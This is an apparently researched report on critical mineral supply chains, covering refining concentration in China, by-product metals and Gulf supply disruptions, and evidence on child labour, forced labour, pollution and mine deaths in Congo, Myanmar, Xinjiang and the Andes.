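Refineries outside the leading countries cost 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run, according to the IEA. That gap would deter most investors, but many buyers could afford to pay more because rare earths are a small part of the cost of a car or robot.

Buyers had little reason to pay extra for minerals refined elsewhere while Chinese supplies were reliable. A carmaker that helped fund a new refinery would have had higher costs than its competitors, which could keep buying from China. The refinery's owners also had to worry that prices would collapse as they had in the 1990s. Even now, lenders want customers under contract before they finance a refinery, while customers want proof that the refinery works before they sign.

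A company with enough money still has to find equipment and skilled staff. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* reports that few companies outside China make separation tanks or the cells that turn oxide into metal, and that delivery can take several years. It also notes gaps in the data engineers need to design a plant, which describe how rare earths divide between the two liquids. China has trained many more specialists. Around 2009, one of Xu's laboratories had 55 doctoral students and 17 postdoctoral researchers.

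Looser pollution rules probably give China less of an advantage than they once did. Lyon reports that Chinese plants have greatly reduced their chemical use and wastewater with a method that can replace some of the base used to control acidity. Operators load the extractant with a lighter rare earth, and the heavier one displaces it without making the water more acidic. A new Western plant must therefore compete with plants that use fewer chemicals as well as plants that follow looser rules.

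The biggest obstacle to refining elsewhere may be that China makes nearly all magnets. A refinery in another country has few customers nearby, even if it solves all its technical problems. It can sell to Chinese magnet makers at Chinese prices or wait for other countries to build magnet plants. Chinese refineries have large, steady buyers close by, which lets them run at full capacity and spread their costs over more metal.

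China's share of rare earth refining nevertheless fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025 as production grew in Malaysia and the United States, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security at risk* (2026). Another part of the same IEA outlook still puts the share above 90% but gives no year, so that figure may use older data or count only the magnet metals, of which China refined 91% in 2024. The 85% figure is better for 2025 because the IEA dates it and explains the change.

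### Refining without the mines

China has about half of the world's rare earth reserves, and southern China and Myanmar have nearly all the commercial deposits of heavy rare earths. These deposits help explain China's lead in rare earths, but a country can dominate refining without large deposits of its own. China refines the most cobalt, lithium and copper, even though the Democratic Republic of the Congo mines the most cobalt, Australia the most lithium and Chile the most copper.

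Copper refining is less concentrated than rare earth refining, with China producing 48% of the world's refined copper. Nickel is the main exception to China's lead. Indonesia is the largest refiner and also mines the ore, so its position depends much more on geology than China's does. The IEA's *Outlook for key minerals* projects that the top three countries' share of nickel mining will rise from 75% in 2024 to 85% in 2035.

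The largest refining country for each key energy mineral had an average share of 70% in 2025, up from 68% in 2020, according to the IEA. To replace everything a country with that share makes, refineries elsewhere would have to more than triple their output. This is a rough upper limit on the increase needed if the country stopped exporting and demand elsewhere stayed the same, because the country uses much of the metal itself.

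The other large refiners provide only limited protection. The top three refining countries had an average combined share of 86% in 2024, according to Engineering News' *Lack of geographic diversification in critical minerals supply a cause for concern*. The second and third largest therefore refined only about 16% between them. Concentration is likely to persist for most of these minerals, since the leading countries accounted for more than three-quarters of the growth in refined supply between 2023 and 2025.

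### Why a higher price brings little extra gallium

Gallium comes mainly from plants that process aluminum ore, with some from zinc production. How much a plant can produce depends on three things:

gallium output = ore processed × gallium per tonne of ore × share recovered

A higher gallium price has little effect on the amount of ore processed. If gallium brings in 2% of a plant's revenue, doubling its price raises revenue by only 2%, which is not enough to justify processing much more ore. The plant can't change the ore's gallium content, so it can respond mainly by recovering a larger share of that gallium.

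A higher gallium price can increase supply considerably if an alumina refinery currently throws its gallium away. But the owner first has to buy and install recovery equipment, and has to believe that the high price will last. Once the refinery recovers nearly all its gallium, an even higher price adds almost no supply. If demand for aluminum falls, gallium output can fall too, even during a gallium shortage.

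Germanium, which comes from zinc ore and coal, has the same problem, as does tellurium, which comes from copper and lead processing. China produces 98% of new gallium, even though other countries also process aluminum ore and could recover gallium from it, so ore alone doesn't determine who produces a by-product. The IEA thinks countries could make supplies of such minor metals more secure at a reasonable cost. However, only one or two companies make the specialized equipment for purifying gallium to the level that chips require.

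### Sulfur and helium from the Gulf

Sulfur and helium are also by-products, and the conflict in the Middle East disrupted supplies of both in 2026. Oil refineries and gas plants remove sulfur from fuel, and chemical plants turn it into sulfuric acid. About half of the sulfur traded by sea passes through the Strait of Hormuz, where the conflict disrupted shipping from February, according to Altiorem's *Global critical minerals outlook series*.

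The shortage mattered most to mines that use acid to dissolve copper from ore. *Acid test*, a Mining.com article about the IEA's 2026 outlook, reports that these mines produce over 15% of the world's newly mined copper. They include mines in the Congo that produce about 1.5 million tonnes a year, almost 45% of the country's copper, and mines in Chile that produce about 1.2 million tonnes. Acid is also used to extract cobalt, so the shortage threatened the supply of two metals used in robots.

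Acid makes up 13% of costs at an average plant of this kind and 20% in the Congo, where carbonate minerals in the ore use up some of the acid. Doubling the price of acid would raise costs by about the same percentages. A mine can stay open despite that increase if copper is expensive enough, but it can't operate without acid. Some producers reportedly had only enough sulfur or acid for 30 to 60 days.

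In May 2026, China responded to the sulfur shortage by restricting its exports of sulfuric acid, according to the IEA. This made acid harder for mines elsewhere to get. Copper smelters were less exposed because they make their own acid from the sulfur in their ore. If the shortage had cut output at the acid-dependent mines by a tenth, the world would have lost about 350,000 tonnes of copper a year. That is about 1.5% of global mine output, but some 70% of the copper Kpler expects new data centers to use in 2026.

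Helium comes from natural gas, and Qatar is the world's largest exporter. The conflict disrupted its production, which affected chip factories and medical equipment. Chip factories use helium to cool silicon wafers because it carries heat well and doesn't react with other materials. Almost none of the helium or sulfuric acid remains in the finished products, so a company that checks only the materials inside its robots and servers would overlook its dependence on both.

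## What is known about the people who mine cobalt by hand?

Roughly 100,000 to 300,000 people mine cobalt and copper by hand in the south of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In recent years they have probably produced 10% to 30% of the country's cobalt. Most started because they could find no other work. In the only survey with a random sample, now almost ten years old, about one miner in eight was under 18. Estimates of pay and forced labor vary widely, partly because researchers chose interviewees differently and used different definitions.

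### From the tunnel to the refinery

Copper and cobalt occur together in a belt of deposits across Lualaba and Haut-Katanga provinces. Artisanal mining was rare there until the state mining company, Gécamines, collapsed in the 1990s and the government ended its near-monopoly. People who had lost their incomes then started digging for themselves.

*Blood Batteries* (Kara, 2025) describes hand mining in Kasulo, a neighborhood of the city of Kolwezi. Kara led a survey of miners for the Rights Lab, a modern slavery research center at the University of Nottingham. Kasulo residents discovered rich ore under their houses in 2014, and diggers have since sunk between one and two thousand shafts there, some of them 60 meters deep. A team of 30 or more typically works underground for 12 hours or longer, following a vein of heterogenite, a cobalt mineral. The tunnels have no supports or ventilation.

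Elsewhere, many miners dig in open pits and trenches. Women and children often wash the ore in rivers or pools and pick out the worthless stones. Women rarely dig, because tradition and superstition keep them out of the diggings at 88% of sites, according to *Artisanal and Small-scale Mining (ASM) of Copper and Cobalt in 2025* (Ciabu, Ombeni and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the German geological survey and Congo's mining ministry.

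Miners sell the ore to traders or take it to a depot, which pays according to weight and cobalt content. Miners at remote sites have to accept whatever the trader offers. *Artisanal Mining, Livelihoods, and Child Labor in the Cobalt Supply Chain* (Faber, Krause and Sánchez de la Sierra, 2017) found that miners received less than half, and perhaps as little as 6%, of what traders farther along the chain got for ore of the same purity. Diggers at Mutoshi, a large site near Kolwezi, told Kara's team that police and other state agents also regularly demanded bribes of about 8 cents.

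Trucks then carry the ore from the depots to processing plants, which mix it with ore from industrial mines. They turn this into a partly refined product, usually cobalt hydroxide, and most of it goes to China for refining. After that, nobody can tell which cobalt came from artisanal miners. Kara's researchers followed sacks of ore from mines to depots and on to processing plants, taking notes by hand because photography would have put them at risk. Amnesty International's *This Is What We Die For* (2016), written with the Congolese group Afrewatch, had already documented traders buying ore in areas where child labor was common and selling it to Congo Dongfang Mining, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Huayou Cobalt, according to a summary by the electronics news site Evertiq.

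Some of the mixing happens even earlier. Ciabu and colleagues found that 98% of artisanal sites are on land where someone else holds the mining permit. Kara's team watched miners climb the wall of an industrial mine in Kolwezi, dig inside and sell the ore to depots just outside. Residents said the depots worked for the mines, but the researchers could not always confirm the final buyer.

### How many people dig, and how much do they produce?

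| Source | Period | Miners | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | 2015 | 110,000–150,000 | commonly cited estimate |
| Faber and colleagues | 2016–17 | 37,000 | random sample of households near mines |
| Kara | 2021–23 | 273,000–314,000 | site visits and local estimates |
| Mongabay | 2024 | about 200,000 | none given |
| Ciabu and colleagues | April–June 2025 | 112,000 | visits to 75 of 90 mapped sites |

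Mongabay's *For DRC's artisanal miners, promise of formalization has yielded little* (2024) gives a figure between the two most recent field estimates. Faber and colleagues' figure is low because it covers only people living in mining communities, though it includes a few who work at industrial mines. The survey also took place at the start of the rainy season, when some miners switch to farming.

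Kara's estimate is more than twice that of Ciabu and colleagues, and most of the difference comes from small sites. Kara puts 148,000 to 169,000 miners at 16 major sites and another 125,000 to 145,000 at 89 smaller ones, an average of at least 1,400 per smaller site. Ciabu and colleagues found 86,751 miners at the seven largest sites and an average of about 380 at the other 68. Guards or managers turned the researchers away from 15 sites. If those sites had as many miners as the average site the researchers visited, the total would be about 135,000, still less than half of Kara's lower figure.

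Neither count is very precise. Kara's team tried a standard statistical method for counting mobile populations but abandoned it because it was too difficult and sometimes too dangerous. They relied on their own impressions and on figures from miners and cooperatives. Kara's total is also for the dry season, when the most people dig. An older estimate quoted by Faber and colleagues is 67,000 to 79,000 permanent cobalt miners, with about a third more at the seasonal peak.

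Estimates of the artisanal share of Congo's cobalt also vary. Amnesty International reported a government estimate of 20% of exports. The report *Making Mining Safe and Fair* gives 15 to 30%, while Mongabay gives 10 to 20% for copper and cobalt together. *Uranium in cobalt-hydroxide exports from the Democratic Republic of the Congo* suggests that artisanal miners produced most of the country's cobalt before 2008, when companies were still building the industrial mines. The share can't be calculated from official statistics because processing plants report artisanal and industrial cobalt together.

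The number of artisanal miners depends on the price of cobalt, since someone with a shovel can start digging when it rises and stop when it falls. An industrial mine that produces cobalt alongside copper has large fixed costs and usually keeps running as long as copper is profitable. The artisanal share of output therefore tends to rise and fall with the cobalt price.

Artisanal miners can switch between cobalt and copper because the same deposits contain zones rich in each. The price of cobalt fell from an average of about $16 a pound in 2024 to as low as $9.50 in 2025, and Congo suspended cobalt exports in February 2025. Ciabu and colleagues found that miners increasingly dug copper-rich ore that year and produced less cobalt. A company that switches to cobalt-free batteries may therefore still depend on these miners for some of the copper in its robots and data centers.

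### What miners earn

The miners in Kara's survey earned an average of $3.28 a day, or about 35 cents an hour. Men earned $3.52 a day and women $1.84. In a survey by Faber and colleagues several years earlier, miners made an average of $11.45 a week after expenses for 38 hours of work, or 30 cents an hour. The median was only 93 cents a week, probably because many teams earn nothing until they reach good ore or sell a batch.

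Ciabu and colleagues report much higher earnings than Kara does, with 94% of miners earning more than the minimum wage. Of the 320 miners in their chart, 301 made at least $5 per workday and 211 made at least $10. The median is between $10 and $20, or three to six times Kara's average.

Little of the gap comes from Kara interviewing more women than a survey of diggers would include, since even the men averaged only $3.52. The switch to copper may have raised incomes by 2025. The two surveys may also have measured income differently, for example before or after paying for tools, transport and helpers. Ciabu and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 320 miners, and their team, which includes government officials, may have met more miners from the better-organized sites. Miners may also have understated their incomes to Kara's team in the hope of receiving help. Faber and colleagues considered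 this risk in their own survey but thought it was small.

Ciabu and colleagues also say that these incomes are well above the global poverty line, but that line applies to each person. The average household in Faber and colleagues' survey had six members. If a miner earning $3.28 a day supported such a household alone, each person would have about 55 cents, or less than $1 after adjusting for Congo's lower prices. An income of $12 a day would give each person about $3 after the same adjustment, which is above the $2.15 line that Kara cites, but only if the miner worked every day.

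### How many miners are children?

Amnesty International and Afrewatch drew worldwide attention to child labor in cobalt mining with interviews from May 2015. One of the researchers told Jeppesen (2017, *Is child labor the price for e-cars?*) that the youngest child they met had first gone into the mines at seven. Another child, aged 13, went to school in the mornings when his father could afford it and sorted and washed ore every afternoon. Interviews like these can prove that children work in the mines and show how their ore reaches buyers, but not how common child labor is, because the researchers went looking for it.

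Faber and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to measure how common it is. They identified 426 communities near mines, picked 150 at random and interviewed about 18 households in each, 2,635 in all. Apple, BMW, Samsung SDI and Sony, which had an interest in the result, helped pay for the survey. The researchers kept ownership of the data and say no sponsor tried to influence them.

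An estimated 4,714 children worked in mining, about 13% of the mining workforce in these communities. Half of the children were 15 to 17 years old, and 8% were under 10. Sorting ore was the most common job, followed by digging at the surface. The reported margin of error is less than half a percentage point, which is much too small. The sample included only 179 child miners among roughly 1,500 mining workers, so it should be at least 1.6 points.

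Parents may also have underreported child labor. When interviewers spoke to children separately, 7% said they had worked in mining at some point, while parents reported this for only 4.3%. If parents underreported current work at the same rate, the number of child miners would be about 7,700. That is still well below the 20,000 to 40,000 in earlier reports, but many of those reports covered all of the former Katanga province and included other minerals.

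In Kara's survey, 9.2% of respondents were child laborers, which Kara defined as those under 18 who worked at least four hours a day and did not attend school. Including children who also attended school would have almost doubled the figure, to perhaps 17 or 18%. Kara's team could interview children only with the consent of a parent, guardian or shelter, so it probably missed many who worked alone.

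Ciabu and colleagues saw 100 to 200 children directly involved in mining. Children dug at six of the 75 sites and washed, carried or traded ore at 15. The count of children should probably be read as a minimum, since children can leave when officials arrive and many do jobs other than digging. At Kikwanda, a single site near Lubumbashi, Kara's researchers saw 700 to 800 children working in trenches and rinsing ore.

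Families say poverty is the main reason their children work. In Faber and colleagues' survey, 23% of the poorest fifth of households had a child working outside the home, compared with 9% of the richest fifth. Most of these children did farm work or housework for other families. Kara writes that school fees of around $5 a month can be enough to force a child to leave school. At the average income in Kara's survey, a parent earns that in a day and a half.

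### When is the work forced labor?

The International Labour Organization (ILO) defines forced labor as work that a person does involuntarily and under threat of a penalty. Its guidance lists 11 warning signs, including violence, withheld wages, debt bondage and excessive hours. It doesn't require a fixed number of signs, and in some cases one can be enough.

Kara used a stricter rule. To be counted as in forced labor, a miner had to report restricted movement, physical or sexual violence, and intimidation or threats, plus at least three of the other eight signs. By this rule, 36.8% of the 1,431 miners were in forced labor. Answers to other questions in the same survey lead to very different figures.

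| What miners reported | Share of miners |
|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 4.4% |
| Debt bondage | 6.5% |
| Forced labor by Kara's rule | 36.8% |
| Threats or abuse | 54.6% |
| Would rather quit but cannot | 69.4% |
| Started for survival or lack of an alternative | 87.8% |

The last two rows mostly describe poverty. A miner who cannot quit because the family would go hungry is in a terrible position, but this does not meet the ILO's definition of forced labour unless somebody also uses threats or coercion. Combining the two can make the evidence sound stronger than it is. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre headlined its notice about the survey *DRC: Majority of cobalt miners trapped in forced labour* (2025), although the survey's figure was 36.8%.

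Debt can be used to coerce diggers. In Kasulo, the owner of a house often lends money to a team while it digs a shaft under the property. The owner or an agent later sells the ore and gives the diggers 40 or 50% of the reported price, which they cannot easily check. The diggers face threats if they produce too little. Kara found debt bondage among 10 of 32 respondents in Kasulo (31%), a small sample, and among 24% of 90 respondents at Mutoshi, where cooperatives made the loans.

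The survey's main weakness is that researchers approached people at the sites instead of drawing a random sample. Miners with the most to complain about may have been more willing to talk, while those under the tightest control may have been unable to. Kara also excluded many hundreds of people who started the interview but didn't finish it. The forced labor rate varied greatly between sites. It was 13% at Kamilombe, for example, but 52% at Shabara and 61% at Tilwezembe, where only 23 miners took part.

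The choice of sites does not seem to have distorted the overall figure much. Weighting each site by Kara's estimate of how many people work there gives a forced labor rate of about a third. But the weighting cannot correct for bias in who agreed to talk at each site. The survey is good evidence that serious coercion occurs at many mines, and weaker evidence that it affects a third of all miners.

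### The dispute over *Cobalt Red*

Kara was already well known for *Cobalt Red* (2023), a bestselling book about Congo's cobalt mines. It argues that phone and car companies profit from conditions close to slavery and that their claims of clean supply chains are false. Some Congolese and academic researchers objected to its methods and said it portrays miners as helpless victims.

*Blood Batteries* repeats several of the book's claims about particular places. Kara reported that a fenced mining area run by Congo Dongfang Mining in Kasulo had several hundred tunnels, no safety equipment and widespread debt bondage. At Mutoshi, a company had set up a "model mine" and promised fair wages and no child labor. Kara found that children were digging there and wages went unpaid for weeks or months, but also that sanitation was better and women were safer.

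*Blood Batteries* partly answers the objections about method. It sets out its definitions and results for each site, and a professor at the University of Lubumbashi managed the fieldwork with Kara. But some of its broader claims go beyond the evidence. For example, Kara writes that everyone living on land under mining permits had to leave when the government issued the permits. That cannot be literally true, because nearly all the artisanal sites that Ciabu and colleagues mapped are on such land, and some have villages beside them.

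Kara's own data also suggest that not all miners are helpless. In Kasulo, where pay was highest, 41% of respondents said they liked the work, and only half said they had started because they had no alternative. Many had come hoping to strike it rich. But Kasulo was unusual, and only 15% of respondents across the whole survey said they liked the work.

### Illness, pollution and deaths

Almost two-thirds of the miners in Kara's survey reported a chronic illness or injury, such as breathing problems, skin disease or back pain. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the illness comes from mining. Studies that compare miners or their neighbors with other people are more informative.

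*High human exposure to cobalt and other metals in Katanga* describes urine tests on 351 people, 311 living within 10 km of a mine or smelter and 40 living 400 km outside the mining area. Those in the mining area had higher levels of every metal tested except nickel, though differences in diet, water and soil may also have contributed.

RAID, a British group that investigates corporate abuses, lists a later study with a closer comparison in its *Annexe 1 Selected Studies* (2024). Banza and colleagues (2018) found that people in a Kolwezi neighborhood that had become an artisanal mine had much more cobalt in their blood and urine than people in a nearby area. The difference was greatest among children, who also showed signs of DNA damage. This is strong evidence that living beside a mine exposes people to cobalt, but it does not show how many will become ill.

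*Metal mining and birth defects* (2020), by Van Brusselen, Kayembe-Kitenge, Mbuyi-Musanzayi and colleagues, compared 138 babies in Lubumbashi who had visible birth defects with 108 who did not. Van Brusselen said in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pollution causing birth defects in children of DRC cobalt miners* that miners had a higher risk of having a child with a defect, though the cause was still unclear. A study of this kind cannot rule out every other difference between the families as an explanation. The 138 cases came from 133,662 births, or about one in 970. Even if mining raised the risk several times, a miner's child would be very unlikely to have such a defect, unless hospitals missed many cases.

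Tunnel collapses are the most immediate danger, but deaths are hard to count because survivors often cannot recover the bodies. Kara thinks more than a thousand people have probably died in Kasulo's tunnels but knows of no count. At Mpupé, a site in Haut-Katanga with 4,000 to 5,000 miners, diggers described two collapses in 16 months that buried 40 to 50 people. If they were right and nobody survived, collapses alone killed between one in 170 and one in 100 miners there each year. Mpupé may be unusually dangerous, so its death rate is weak evidence about the whole region.

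### Industrial mines and evictions

Industrial mines produce most of Congo's cobalt, but buying only from them does not avoid all the abuses. Companies and the government have repeatedly removed people to make room for these mines. More than 550 households in Kasulo lost their homes after Congo Dongfang Mining received its concession there in 2017. People near Étoile, an industrial mine outside Lubumbashi, told Kara's researchers that its expansion had displaced several villages and that they had to find new homes themselves.

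Artisanal miners also face eviction from land that companies hold but have not yet mined. In 2019, security forces expelled more than 10,000 of them from two of the country's largest industrial sites, according to Crisis Group's *Mineral Concessions* (2020). Cuvelier's *Making Sense of Repressive Actions Against Artisanal Miners* (2020) examines the army's role in such evictions, including at the Tenke Fungurume concession. It quotes a mining consultant who compared displacing miners to "whack-a-mole" and predicted that soldiers would end up brutalizing them to keep them from returning. Crisis Group also reports that local politicians sometimes worsen these conflicts by encouraging miners to confront the companies.

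About 40% of the 38 people interviewed at the Étoile mine reported threats or abuse, which Kara attributes to company officials and security forces. The researchers could not confirm every account, and guards at the neighboring Ruashi mine refused to let them in.

Pollution from industrial mines affects many people who have never worked in one. Kara's project found heavy metals in water around Kolwezi at 10 to 930 times the World Health Organization's recommended maximum, and blames dumping by mining companies. *Lualaba and Haut-Katanga, DRC*, by the American environmental group Earthworks, also links decades of industrial pollution to breathing problems and lost farmland. But artisanal miners wash ore in the same rivers, so the metal levels alone do not show who is responsible.

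### Why people do it, and what else they could do

When Faber and colleagues asked people why they had started mining, 56% said it was the only work available. Another 14% said it paid better than the alternatives, and 12% had started after having a child. The share with no alternative was much higher in Kara's survey, at 88%, partly because that category also included people who mined to survive.

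The household survey also reached people who had left mining, whom researchers at a mine would miss. Of the 2,586 people it recorded as having ever mined, 1,180, or nearly half, had stopped, at least for a season. The most common reason was danger, which 35% gave, while 20% had found something better. Kara found that about 70% of current miners would like to quit but cannot. The two findings are compatible because miners with the best alternatives are likely to leave first.

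Industrial mines offer few artisanal miners a job. Only 10% of the mining workers in Faber and colleagues' survey had been employed by an industrial company. According to Crisis Group, companies often keep artisanal miners away from deposits too small for industrial mining. The region also has few places where people can dig legally, and just 2% of the sites that Ciabu and colleagues mapped were in official artisanal zones.

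Farming is the most common alternative to hand mining, and many families already move between the two with the seasons. But farmland is becoming scarcer around the mines. Satellite images show that the cultivated area around Kolwezi shrank by 27% between 2009 and 2021, as the mines and the city grew.

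## What are conditions like where the other metals are mined?

Robots would rely on Myanmar's heavy rare earths far more than on Congo's cobalt, yet researchers know much less about the people who mine the rare earths. Landslides have killed miners in Myanmar, and the mines have poisoned nearby streams. At Rubaya in eastern Congo, which supplies about 15% of the world's tantalum, rebels control the mine, and a collapse in January 2026 killed more than 200 people. In Xinjiang, in western China, the main concern is that the state forces people to work. In the salt flats of Chile and Argentina, the main dispute is over water.

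### Heavy rare earths from Kachin

Kachin State, on Myanmar's border with China, produced about 57% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2023, according to an Adamas Intelligence estimate in EarthRights' *Kachin, a Sacrifice Zone for the Green Transition* (2025). The IEA puts Myanmar's share at over 40% in 2024. At those shares, a typical humanoid robot with 57 g of dysprosium would contain 23 to 32 g from Myanmar.

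Miners in Kachin leach the clay in place by injecting a chemical such as ammonium sulfate into a hillside through pipes. The solution drains into pools, where workers make the metals settle out. The process generally takes 150 to 400 days, according to the Stimson Center's *Rare Earth Mining in Myanmar Expands to TNLA-Held Territory*. Trucks take the product to China, and the miners abandon the hill and move to the next one.

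China used to do more of this mining at home. Its authorities have estimated that cleaning up the damage in Jiangxi province would cost about $5.6 billion and full recovery would take 50 to 100 years. Jiangxi closed many of its heavy rare earth mines in 2016, and the industry moved across the border. Crisis Group's *Rare earths* estimates from satellite images that the mined area in Kachin grew from 1,622 hectares in 2018 to 3,565 in 2025.

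A militia allied with Myanmar's army controlled the main mining area until late 2024, when the Kachin Independence Army captured it. The Kachin Independence Organisation, the political wing of the group that captured it, now receives the revenue. China closed the border to rare earths, then let a reduced amount through, and fully reopened the trade by late October 2025.

EarthRights urged the KIO to stop the mining until it knew how much damage the militia's mines had done. Instead, the KIO announced in January 2026 that it had agreed with Chinese companies to look for ways to reduce the damage. Miners said the restrictions were limited, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *KIO claims environmental agreement with Chinese rare-earth miners* (2026).

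Chinese companies have also opened mines in parts of Shan State, farther south, that other armed groups control. The mined area there tripled between 2024 and 2025, according to Crisis Group. Even if the KIO enforced strict rules, companies could move some production to these areas.

### What the mining does to workers and streams

Two landslides at Kachin's rare earth mines killed at least 35 workers in June 2024. Liquid injected into the slopes weakens them, and heavy rain can then bring them down. A community leader told EarthRights' local contacts that miners often develop kidney disease and breathing problems after a year or two. A miner in Global Witness' *Myanmar's poisoned mountains* said the pay was good but the fumes made even healthy people dizzy.

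Workers quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Local communities and workers allege Chinese rare earth mines of multiple instances* described late wages, unexplained deductions and a lack of written contracts. A cook worked about 10 hours a day with two days off a month. One man said some Chinese supervisors fired women who refused their advances. He also said the family of a Myanmar worker who died received at most 100,000 yuan, while a Chinese worker's family could receive more than ten times as much.

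Nobody seems to have surveyed a random sample of Kachin's rare earth miners, so it is unclear how common these abuses are. The number of miners is also uncertain.

The evidence of pollution is stronger. *Environmental Forensics and Preliminary Impact Assessment of Water and Soil Contamination* (Phenrat, 2025) reports results from water and soil that EarthRights and the Kachin group BRIDGE collected at five places in February 2024. A stream above the mines had a pH of 6.88, close to neutral. Water from a working mine had a pH of 3.30, making it about 3,800 times as acidic, and contained about 30 times as much ammonia. A creek below the mines had more arsenic, cadmium and lead than the World Health Organization allows in drinking water.

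Water draining from a mine more than ten years old was almost as acidic as water from the working one, so the pollution can continue long after miners leave. The topsoil was mostly clean. Phenrat concludes that the pollution reached the creeks underground, through drainage from higher slopes or through direct dumping, rather than by washing over the surface.

Phenrat, an engineer at Naresuan University in Thailand, calls the study preliminary. It covers only five places over four days, and some of its most dramatic numbers are easy to misread. Dysprosium reached 6,468 times its upstream level, but such a ratio can be large simply because clean water contains almost no dysprosium.

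The study also did not measure how many people drink the water or become ill. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rare earth mining in Myanmar's Chipwi region drives environmental destruction* cites a report by a local group, Myanmar Resource Watch, that more than 96% of households in Chipwi, the main mining township, lack clean drinking water. That figure alone doesn't show how many had clean water before the mines opened.

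### Arsenic in Thailand's rivers

The Kok and Sai rivers flow from Shan State into northern Thailand and on toward the Mekong. Thai officials first detected excess arsenic in the Kok in March 2025, according to Xinhua's *Thailand, Myanmar agree on joint monitoring of border rivers* (2026). The highest reading was 0.026 milligrams per liter, 2.6 times the legal limit. By late October 2026, arsenic exceeded the limit at only one of ten points on the Kok, near the border, but still slightly exceeded it at all three points on the Sai.

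Water tests can miss metals that have settled in the riverbed or built up in animals. Thai authorities have also found heavy metals in the sediment, and tests found dangerous levels of arsenic and lead in shellfish, according to Heath (2026) in *Thailand urges Myanmar to tackle unregulated mining as cross-border river turns toxic*.

The arsenic almost certainly comes from upstream, because levels are highest near the border. It is harder to tell how much comes from rare earth mines and how much from gold mines. Phenrat's team found that the mix of metals in the Kok closely matched its earlier samples from Kachin, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Study links Chinese invested rare earth mines in Myanmar's Shan State*. The team attributed 60 to 70% of the contamination in the Kok to rare earth mining. For the Sai, the share was 45%, according to HaRDstories' *Their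 river gave them everything. Now it runs with poison*.

Those percentages are rough, because Kachin's mines are hundreds of kilometers away and may sit on different rock. Myanmar has asked Thailand for more evidence, according to The Straits Times' *Thailand moves to pin down source of Myanmar mine river pollution* (2026). The two countries agreed in November to test the rivers together. As of December 5, they had not settled whether Thai officials could visit the mines or whether Myanmar would suspend mining for six months, as Thailand had asked (The Straits Times, *Thailand presses for December talks on joint river tests at six sites*, 2026).

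The health evidence in Thailand is still limited. Researchers tested hair and nails from 90 people in February 2025 and found raised arsenic in 16, who also had symptoms such as numb hands and feet. HaRDstories mentions no comparison group, and people can also take in arsenic from wells and food. The economic damage is clearer. Farmers say shoppers avoid their produce, and the manager of an elephant camp on the Kok estimates that it has lost more than 80% of its visitors.

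### Tantalum from Rubaya

Miners at Rubaya dig coltan, the ore of tantalum, by hand for a few dollars a day. The rebel group M23 has controlled the site since 2024. In late 2024, UN experts estimated that M23 was collecting about $800,000 a month in taxes on Rubaya's coltan. In January 2026, they reported that M23 had set up its own administration across much of eastern Congo and controlled much of the coltan production in neighboring South Kivu. The experts estimated that 6,000 to 7,000 Rwandan troops were supporting M23, according to The Northern Miner's *Near 400 feared dead in DRC mine collapse*. Rwanda denies backing the rebels.

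On January 28, 2026, rain-soaked ground at the Rubaya coltan mine in eastern Congo collapsed while people were in the pit. A spokesman for the rebel-appointed governor said more than 200 people had died, including children, according to Reuters' *Over 200 killed in coltan mine collapse in eastern Congo* (2026). An adviser to the governor said at least 227 had died, according to Nation Thailand's *Rubaya coltan mine collapse in eastern Congo kills more than 200*. A toll above 200 is credible because the rebels ran the mine and had little reason to exaggerate the deaths.

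The death toll of another collapse in March is much less certain. AP reported that Congo's government counted at least 200 dead, while an M23 official said bombs, not a landslide, had killed about five people. Each side had a motive to blame the other.

Miners at Rubaya also face violence. Amnesty International interviewed 26 people about Rubaya and a gold mine in South Kivu, and 16 of them said M23 fighters or guards had tortured or mistreated people. Amnesty also documented the deaths of 18 miners, ten of whom were allegedly beaten to death (Boechat, 2026, *Amnesty alleges killings and torture at M23-controlled mines in eastern DR Congo*). Because Amnesty interviewed so few people, the true number of killings could be much higher.

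Smugglers take much of the ore to Rwanda, and from there it enters the world market. *Who Buys Rwanda's Smuggled Coltan?* (2026), a Global Witness report republished by allAfrica, traces more than 2,000 tonnes of it toward electronics makers. When the January collapse interrupted supplies from Rubaya, the price of tantalum ore jumped in Rwanda, according to Argus Media (2026). The jump is some evidence that Rwandan exporters depend on ore from Rubaya, although losing such a large mine could raise prices elsewhere too.

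### Labor transfers in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, the government recruits Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities and places them in factory, mining and farm jobs, often far from home. Human rights groups call these labor transfers forced labor because people who refuse risk punishment. China says the jobs are voluntary and reduce poverty.

*Risk at the Source* (2025), by Global Rights Compliance, an international law foundation based in The Hague, examines the use of these transfers in the lithium, magnesium, titanium and beryllium industries. Magnesium and titanium can make a robot's frame lighter. The foundation identified 77 companies operating in Xinjiang that were at risk of taking part in the transfers, according to Radio Free Asia's *Critical mineral industries in China's far west using Uyghur forced labor* (2025). It also named 68 international companies with possible supply-chain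 links to those companies, according to The Diplomat's *Western Supply Chains Tied to Uyghur Forced Labor in China's Critical Minerals* (2025).

A company can be on the list as "at risk" because its supplier buys metal from Xinjiang, which doesn't prove that forced labor produced the metal in any particular product. The share of the world's supply involved is also hard to estimate. China makes most of the world's magnesium, for instance, but national figures don't show how much comes from Xinjiang.

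Outsiders have little chance of confirming or ruling out forced labor by visiting Xinjiang. Workers cannot speak openly about it, and Chinese law limits what companies can disclose about their suppliers, as campaigners argued in Turkistan Times' *Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region*. A buyer therefore learns very little if an inspector visits a plant there and hears no complaints.

### Lithium, copper and water in the Andes

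Chile and Argentina mined more than a quarter of the world's lithium in 2024, and Chile mines 23% of the world's copper. Most of this lithium comes from salty groundwater, or brine, beneath dry salt flats. Companies pump the brine into shallow ponds and let the sun evaporate the water for a year or more. The brine under Chile's Atacama salt flat is about 0.15% lithium. If a plant recovers half of that, producing the 0.25 kg of lithium in a humanoid robot's battery takes about a third of a tonne of brine.

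Brine is unfit for drinking or irrigation, so the dispute is over whether pumping it also drains the fresh water and lagoons around the salt flat, which Indigenous Atacameño communities and wildlife depend on. Researchers disagree, partly because they measured different things.

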